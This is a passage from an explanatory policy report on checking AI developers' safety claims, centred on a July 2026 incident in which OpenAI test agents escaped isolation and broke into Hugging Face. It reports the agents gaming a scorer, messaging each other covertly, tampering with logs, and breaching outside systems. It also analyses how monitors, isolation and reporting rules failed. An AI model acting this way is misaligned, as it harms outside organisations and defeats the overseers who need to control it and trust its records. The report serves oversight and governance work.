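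Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core series. The AI group had a somewhat higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A developer's claim of "no significant uplift" would accurately describe the trial, but the data are also compatible with AI more than doubling a beginner's chances of success on a typical task.

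A larger trial could narrow that range. If AI doubled the share of people who finished the series from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, almost six times as many as took part. Recruiting and supervising them would take longer still, so the result would come too late for a review of 30 or even 60 days.

Models had changed a lot by the time the smaller trial's results came out. On METR's chart, the 50% time horizon rose from about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the results. The chart measures software tasks, so it doesn't show that models had become four times better at helping in a laboratory. Even so, nobody could assume that the trial's result still held for the newest models, whereas a result for a chemical still holds if the chemical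 hasn't changed.

The trial is still useful for judging faster tests. Language models had been doing very well on written biology questions, but in the trial they gave beginners at most modest help with lab work. An official who relied on the written scores in 2025 would probably have overestimated the danger. It would take another trial to find out whether the same is true of a model released in late 2026.

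## Checking a claim about safety measures: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A developer that can't say exactly what its model can do may still argue that the model is safe to train and test because it can't get out. OpenAI relied on isolation in July 2026, when it tested the hacking skills of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published a detailed account, so readers can judge which checks might have exposed the problem and how early.

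### From the first message to the published reports

The test had 898 tasks. In each one, an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for help on other companies' systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

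Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, and many kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the software didn't include the check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
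| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and starts repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes the repairs; agents get back online and set up a new message board the same day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and obtain credentials and some private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
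| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, and says so publicly the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The assurance that the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another was wrong in May and again on 8 July. Even if a document had described the repairs that day accurately in every detail, the conclusion that testing could safely resume would have been false.

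OpenAI had some of the evidence it needed, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. The company missed or failed to act on several other warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent had written in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", so a monitor reading that text in time might have raised the alarm.

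Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI's agents had used and heard that they had already been cancelled.

### What the outside investigators could establish

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate what the agents did and why. They worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short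 summary that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer, including by trying to tamper with logs.

OpenAI decided which period the reviewers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt give it as 7 to 13 July, while the web version by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first signs in May and the days up to 19 July, when the agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. It also wasn't the reviewers' job to judge how well OpenAI's security staff had responded.

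The causes are also uncertain. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and more elaborate cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's analysis of its own data. METR wants independent investigators to test such explanations and examine whether the planned remedies would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

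The investigators stated that OpenAI had made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, apart from those they noted. That is reassuring about the period they studied, but a company can limit an investigation much more by choosing the dates it covers than by redacting text. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter suggested making this compulsory for sufficiently severe incidents.

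### Testing the incident clocks on real dates

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. All three deadlines run from when the developer finds out, so they don't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. Two other cases from 2026 illustrate this.

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later cited an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent had accessed information on a government website without authorisation.

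Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The table applies both reporting deadlines to these dates, treating the first known statement to the public or the affected government as if it were the report. The comparison assumes that each event would count as a reportable incident, though some might not under California's short list.

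| Incident | Began | Developer found out | Developer told outsiders | Within 72 hours of discovery? | Within 15 days of discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | No | Only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August |
| Anthropic's breaches | April | – | 30 July | Only if Anthropic found out on or after 27 July | Only if Anthropic found out on or after 15 July |

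OpenAI passes both tests for the Hugging Face break-in, although Hugging Face had made it public five days earlier. If the deadlines had run from the break-in itself, OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour deadline by a week. Under a 15-day deadline, the Medicare report would have been at least eight weeks late, and a report of the earliest Anthropic breach would have been late by almost 11 weeks or more.

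A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can favour the less careful company. Suppose Kestrel's developer detects an escape within an hour but breaks California's rule by taking 16 days to report it. A rival without monitoring learns of a similar escape only when the victim tells it 90 days later, and reports it 15 days after that. The rival has complied, although its warning came 89 days later than the one from Kestrel's developer.

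It may also be unclear when a company "discovered" something. If the observations in late May counted as discovery, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. But the team may not have seen anything that looked like a reportable incident. In that case, a duty to report near misses would help more than a shorter deadline.

A better rule would keep counting the deadline from discovery, but require the report to give two dates, the first trace in the logs and the day someone noticed it. Companies can't report what they don't know, and if the deadline ran from the event, a company that found a six-month-old breach would already be late and might be tempted to keep quiet. With both dates, officials could compare how quickly companies detect breaches, and set a separate standard for monitoring. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the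 British cyber security agency NCSC, warned after the incidents that companies couldn't rely solely on detection after the fact.

### What different safety measures leave behind

An auditor can check a safety measure by reading about it, by inspecting records of how it worked, or by trying to defeat it.

| Claim | Document review | Log inspection | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: agents can't reach the internet or one another | Whether the design covers every known connection | Contacts that the system recorded | Whether a strong attacker can get out today |
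| Monitoring: the company will notice misconduct | Which models and activities the monitor covers | How quickly staff dealt with past alerts | What share of planted incidents the monitor catches |
| Misuse filters: the product blocks dangerous requests | Which requests the filter should block | What it blocked and, in a sample, what it let through | How much time and skill testers need to get past it |
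| Security of weights: nobody can steal the model | Who may open or copy the files | Who did so, if the log is intact | Whether hired attackers can get a copy |
| Staff procedures: people will report problems and stop unsafe work | Who must decide what, and by when | When staff raised past problems and what happened next | Whether they react correctly to an unannounced drill |

A document review takes the least work and can reveal gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its process for assessing and reducing risks to models the company has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases". A careful reader could have asked whether the process covered a research model like the one that led the break-in, but could not have learned from the document that the isolation didn't work.

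Isolation is especially hard to verify because failed escape attempts, like failed capability tests, don't prove that a better attempt would fail. The result can also become outdated when a stronger model arrives. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out of its research systems. This is a sensible way to keep the test up to date, but an outside auditor would still need to know how hard those models try.

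OpenAI made a much more precise claim about monitoring in August, when it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

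An auditor could check both times in the alert logs. But like the legal deadlines, they run only from when the monitor detects something. To estimate how often it misses an escape, the auditor could plant 50 harmless imitations. If the monitor catches 45, its detection rate is 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. If the model identifies the imitations as tests, the detection rate for real escapes could be lower.

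The auditor should also ask how many false alarms there are. Suppose Kestrel's monitor reads a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Checking those 1,000 false alerts at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or the full working day of more than 60 people. If the company has six people to do this, the 30-minute promise is hard to believe unless software filters out most of the alerts first. OpenAI uses automated investigators for this, so an auditor would need to test those as well.

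OpenAI's technical report on the incident also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the break-in as unsafe. An auditor could check this by running the July transcripts through those guardrails. The auditor would need to use the July version, because OpenAI improved the monitor for its later review with hindsight about the incident. Even if the claim is true, it only shows that the company had a useful safeguard and wasn't using it where it was needed.

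Logs are good evidence only if the agents can't change them. Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked material. At that rate, an auditor who read 20 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 77% chance of reading at least one of these, and might not recognise it. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can overwrite them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This wouldn't help if an agent falsified the record before the system saved it.

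A pass-or-fail result is of little use for misuse filters, since testers nearly always get past them eventually. By December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A developer would tell officials more by reporting how many hours experts needed to get past its filter than by calling the filter "robust".

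Staff procedures are worth checking because failures of communication made a difference at OpenAI. A document review would only have shown who was supposed to tell whom. An auditor who traced the observations of late May through the company's records could have found that they never reached the people handling the July incident. A drill could test for the same fault before a real incident, for instance by giving one team a mock warning and timing how long it takes to reach the head of security.

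Live tests before release also miss failures. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI described a separate case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees using a new model for long tasks had seen failures that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI suspended access to the model while it built new tests.

### Safety cases

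This evidence is easier to judge if someone has written down what each piece is supposed to prove. That is the purpose of a safety case, the kind of structured argument Belfield suggested companies might write before training. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Kestrel's developer might claim that no agent in its next training run will harm an outside system. It could divide this into two smaller claims: the isolation will hold, and if it doesn't, the monitor will catch the agent in time. Each needs its own evidence. Suppose tests suggest that isolation fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is

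0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 runs. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to disable the monitor. If it could do so in half of all escapes, the chance would be

0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055,

or about one in 180. A reviewer should therefore spend less time on the two separate test results than on the assumption that connects them. In July, the agents both got round their isolation and tried to tamper with logs.

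On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review it, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

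The proposal deals with the right stage, because the model that led the break-in was never meant for release and a model report would have come too late, if at all. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By 18 November it said it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

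### Who would judge the case

Under OpenAI's proposal, the judges work for the company. They have the best access to the evidence, and they sometimes say no. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But a manager who vetoes a run delays a product that colleagues have worked on for months. A rule that punishes managers for incidents may help, provided the company doesn't reward them more for finishing quickly.

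The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is above the managers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee is supposed to have an effective right of approval, including over releases. OpenAI described the arrangement more loosely in November, writing that its safety advisers "may" review the company's decisions, with the committee overseeing them. Either way, an outsider would have to trust the company's account of what its reviewers saw.

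OpenAI's leaders have since gone further, proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability limit, but they did not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body. It could make safety cases easier to compare, although the companies would again be setting the standard for their own work.

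American agencies have left the decision with companies too. In voluntary practices published on 16 October, they advise companies to have outside auditors assess their controls and monitoring, and to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The agencies also ask companies to preserve weights and test environments for investigators and to share information about near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

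A British parliamentary committee wants to take the final judgement away from the companies, having heard that they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they meet them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could require independent verification or pause training. This division seems sound, because deciding whether a one-in-180 chance is acceptable isn't a technical question. The regulator would still need staff who could check whether the real figure was one in 180 or one in 20.

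### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The METR and Redwood investigators arrived only after the damage. An evaluator already in place in late May might have heard about the message board from the team that saw it, and could have asked in July whether the repairs had dealt with it.

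Embedded evaluators could also read transcripts during training. Suppose one agent session in 1,000 contains unauthorised messages. An evaluator who read 300 random sessions a day, with software to help, would have a 26% chance of finding such a session on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. But if the company ran millions of sessions, the evaluator would read only a tiny share of them and would almost certainly miss something that happened once in a million sessions.

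Whether the pledges achieve much depends on terms that the companies control, such as how much evidence evaluators may publish. Anthropic restricted this after METR's 11 weeks there. Embedded evaluators would need the right to choose what to examine, talk to staff in private and warn a government without the company's approval. They would also need some protection against losing access after an unwelcome finding. Without these rights, they could still give the company good advice, but outsiders would have little reason to treat them as an independent check.

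Evaluators can also cause incidents. During one of its cyber tests, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident, later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its test systems. Anyone who tests dangerous models should therefore have to meet the same standards of isolation and monitoring as the developer.

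### AISI's October proposals

On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with companies on the technical practices and controls they most urgently need, which could later inform formal standards. Its relevant experience includes testing frontier AI companies' internal monitors. Shared standards would let auditors assess a safety case without relying on the developer's own definition of good isolation.

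AISI said that it doesn't want to mandate requirements, and it has no power to do so. It also has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It didn't get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

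By mid-October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident this would continue, but conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Narayan announced British government amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Near misses could include agents escaping isolation without harming anyone, as OpenAI's did in May.
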